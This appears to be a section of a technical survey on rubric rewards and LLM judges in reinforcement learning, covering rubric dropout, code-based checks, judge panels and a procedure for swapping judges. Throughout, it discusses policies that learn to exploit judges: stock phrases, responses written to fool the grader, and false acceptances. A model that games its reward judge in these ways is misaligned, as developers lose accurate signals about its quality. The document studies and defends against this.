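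Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. GPT-4.1 graded the final comparisons and GPT-4.1-mini gave the rewards, so the two may share some preferences. Their method requires several model calls per prompt in every round, all before training. It also uses one model as attacker, quality judge and repairer, so a flaw that the model cannot detect stays in the rubric, and the model can add a criterion for a flaw that does not exist.

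A complete rubric can still let good content make up for a serious fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each criterion essential or additional. The reward is zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, so clear formatting cannot make up for recommending a dangerous dose. However, the reward is also zero if the judge wrongly fails a response on a single essential criterion.

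### Rubric Dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same criteria at every step, so a stock phrase that satisfies "uses clear language" earns credit every time. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes that credit unreliable by ignoring a random part of the rubric. With ten criteria and a dropout rate of 50%, the software picks five, calculates the weighted reward from those alone, and draws a new set the next time the prompt comes up. It always keeps at least three. The judge grades the full rubric in one call anyway, so the method needs no extra calls.

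The software must grade every response in a group on the same subset of criteria. Suppose two identical responses meet only the first three of six criteria. If the software graded one on the first three and the other on the last three, they would score 1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce one and discourage the other for no reason.

Dropout adds the most noise to responses whose lead over the group mean comes from a single criterion. Suppose two responses each score 0.6 above their group's mean on the full rubric, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth 0.1 each. If the software drops each criterion half the time and does not rescale the result, both leads average 0.3. But the first lead is always either 0.6 or 0, while the second is between 0.2 and 0.4 in 78% of draws. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks aimed at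 one criterion, though they offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

Three sizes of Qwen3 were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much per token, graded responses to prompts from other datasets. The table gives Sonnet's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
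|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout rates of 30% to 50% worked best overall. At 60%, the 8B medical policy scored 27.7, slightly worse than with no dropout. The science gains are fairly convincing because all six are positive and some are large. The medical gains are less convincing. Nearly every figure comes from one run, and a repeat of the 4B medical run at 50% scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than the run without dropout.

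Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. The 8B science policy peaked at 67.5 and then fell 21.5 points without dropout, compared with a peak of 69.8 and a fall of 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping the run without dropout near its peak would have helped far more than continuing with dropout, provided the developer could find the peak with a stronger judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap. Dropout doesn't correct the judge's errors either. At step 600 of the 8B runs with 50% dropout, 35% to 38% of all criteria were still marked as met by GPT-4o-mini but not by the stronger judge.

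Near-duplicate criteria make independent dropout less effective. If three criteria cover the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so the shared requirement is removed half the time. Scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher with block dropout than with independent dropout across the six settings, but the 2.8 comes from the later of two pairs of 4B medical runs. In the earlier pair, scores were 1.1 points lower with block dropout.

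A safety criterion may be too important to ignore at random. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention exempting such criteria as a possible extension, but they did not test it.

### Letting code decide

Flattery in a response does not affect a program that compares a number with a target. Yu and colleagues use such a program wherever a criterion allows it, and 61% of the criteria in their test set of questions about images did. A language model first extracts a value from the response, such as a time or a list, and the program compares it with the correct one. The extractor receives neither the correct value nor the image, so it cannot copy the answer from either. A judge grades the remaining criteria.

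The researchers tested this arrangement on 1,000 deliberately bad responses, 250 of each type. The table gives false-positive rates.

| Bad response | Code where possible | Judge for everything |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 21.2% |

On ordinary responses, accuracy was 95.0% with the program and 95.3% without it, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the benefit. Hiding the correct value from the extractor mattered about as much as using the program. When the extractor could read the correct value, the rate for responses with no final answer rose to 15.7%.

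The extractor is still a weak point because it can pick up a correct value from the working of a response that never gives a final answer. On responses written to fool the grader, criteria checked by code had a higher false-positive rate (21.4%) than criteria scored by the judge (13.7%). The full system beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 benchmarks, but the rubrics, the aggregation and the checking all changed at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checking. Code also cannot check whether an explanation is clear or a warning is adequate, so it helps least with the open-ended tasks for which developers most need judges.

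### Panels of judges

For criteria that need judgment, developers can take a majority vote of several models. The benefit depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If each judge misjudges 20% of responses and half of those errors are shared by all the judges, the vote will still be wrong on that shared 10% of responses.

| Judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared |
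|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

Adding more judges cannot bring the right-hand column below 10%. Requiring all three judges to accept a response would not reduce the shared errors either, and if the judges erred as often on good responses as on bad ones, it would reject 37% of the good ones.

Real judges share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The 1,000 items each had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

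effective votes = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items. If the judges had made errors independently at the same individual rates, it would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets it beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the 94% predicted.

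A panel still helps a developer who does not know which judge is best. Kohli's judges averaged about 67.5% individually, so the panel was better than a typical member. Han and Kim found the same limits in their Arena comparisons, where a five-judge majority had a tau of 0.778 with the human ranking, compared with 0.889 for each of the two best judges. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on 14 pairs of systems, but only seven of those conclusions matched the human ones. When Han and Kim also required Claude Haiku 4.5 to agree with Luna, seven of the eight remaining conclusions matched, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no conclusion.

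Both studies used panels for evaluation, not for reward. In training, a majority vote among three judges should block an exploit that works on only one of them, but the policy could still learn one that works on two. A panel would also multiply the compute needed for every grade, so it may be more useful as an occasional check on a training judge that needs less compute.

### Replacing one judge with another

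A developer may have to change judges because a provider withdraws a model or raises its price. If the developer adjusts the new judge's prompt until its grades match a small trusted set, the judge may still grade other examples poorly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a single-author field report, describes such a case. Wahi tuned a judge that rates code from 1 to 5. Its scores matched the reference exactly on 80% of the 15 directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

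These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54. If the judge scored the tuning directories the same way both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest. The sample was also so small that, even without tuning, 12 matches out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

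The following procedure is an inference from failures that separate studies measured, not a protocol that any of them tested as a whole.

1. Save complete groups of responses from the current policy, and grade the same text with both judges. Liu and colleagues' judges agreed well with their reference on existing responses, yet policies still learned to exploit them. A few hundred prompts with eight responses each would give several thousand pairs, although that size is a rough guess. If the new judge's prompt needs tuning, tune it on one part of the set and test it once on the rest.

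2. Count unreadable replies and refusals before comparing any scores. In Wahi's early prototype, the software recorded a 3 whenever it could not read a rating. An automatic optimiser then replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder, the judge stopped giving ratings, and the resulting row of 3s came closer to the human scores than the real ratings had (an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96). The software selected the broken prompt. Refusals need their own count because schema-enforced output may not prevent them. In Han and Kim's study, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 76 of 10,000 requests, while Haiku, Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused none.

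3. Grade the set twice with each judge to find the noise floor. If the old judge reverses 6% of pairs between its own two runs, and the two judges disagree on 7%, the replacement has changed little. If they disagree on 20%, it has changed a lot. Kim and colleagues used repeated calls in this way to measure the effect of reversing a scale, and applying the method to a change of judge is an inference.

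4. Compare false acceptances, using a stronger judge from a third company as the reference. Total error can hide their direction. On the 8B medical policy trained without dropout, Yang, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini accepted 41.5% of criteria against the stronger judge's verdict and rejected only 2.5% against it. The set should also include near-empty answers and other known tricks, and an exposure audit can show which of them the policy is likely to write.

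5. Compare the order of responses within each group and the tie rate, since GRPO ignores a constant difference in scores. The most direct test is to calculate the advantages from both judges' rewards and read the responses whose advantage changes sign. This test is an inference from the GRPO formula. Crowded scores need attention too. Yu and colleagues describe a text-similarity measure that gave over 0.9 to responses with one mistake and with ten. They stretch such scores within the group before combining criteria, which restores the difference but can also magnify noise.

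6. Rescale the new rewards only if their scale affects training, as it does with a fixed reward threshold, a mean over the whole batch or a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO needs no rescaling. Suppose the old judge's rewards average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the new judge's average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The conversion is 0.55 + 2 × (new reward − 0.70). If the offset differs between subjects, each needs its own conversion. None of this can repair a wrong order or break a tie.

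7. Train briefly from the same checkpoint with each judge, and have an independent judge grade both policies. Zhang, Li and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy often failed to predict which prompt format would train the better policy, so the earlier steps cannot replace this one. More than one run per judge is advisable, given the gap of 3.1 points between two dropout runs with the same settings. A short trial can rule out a bad judge but cannot clear a good one. In the 8B medical run without dropout, the stronger judge's score rose until about step 240 before it fell, so a 100-step trial would have shown only improvement. The independent judge therefore needs to keep grading a sample of responses after the switch.
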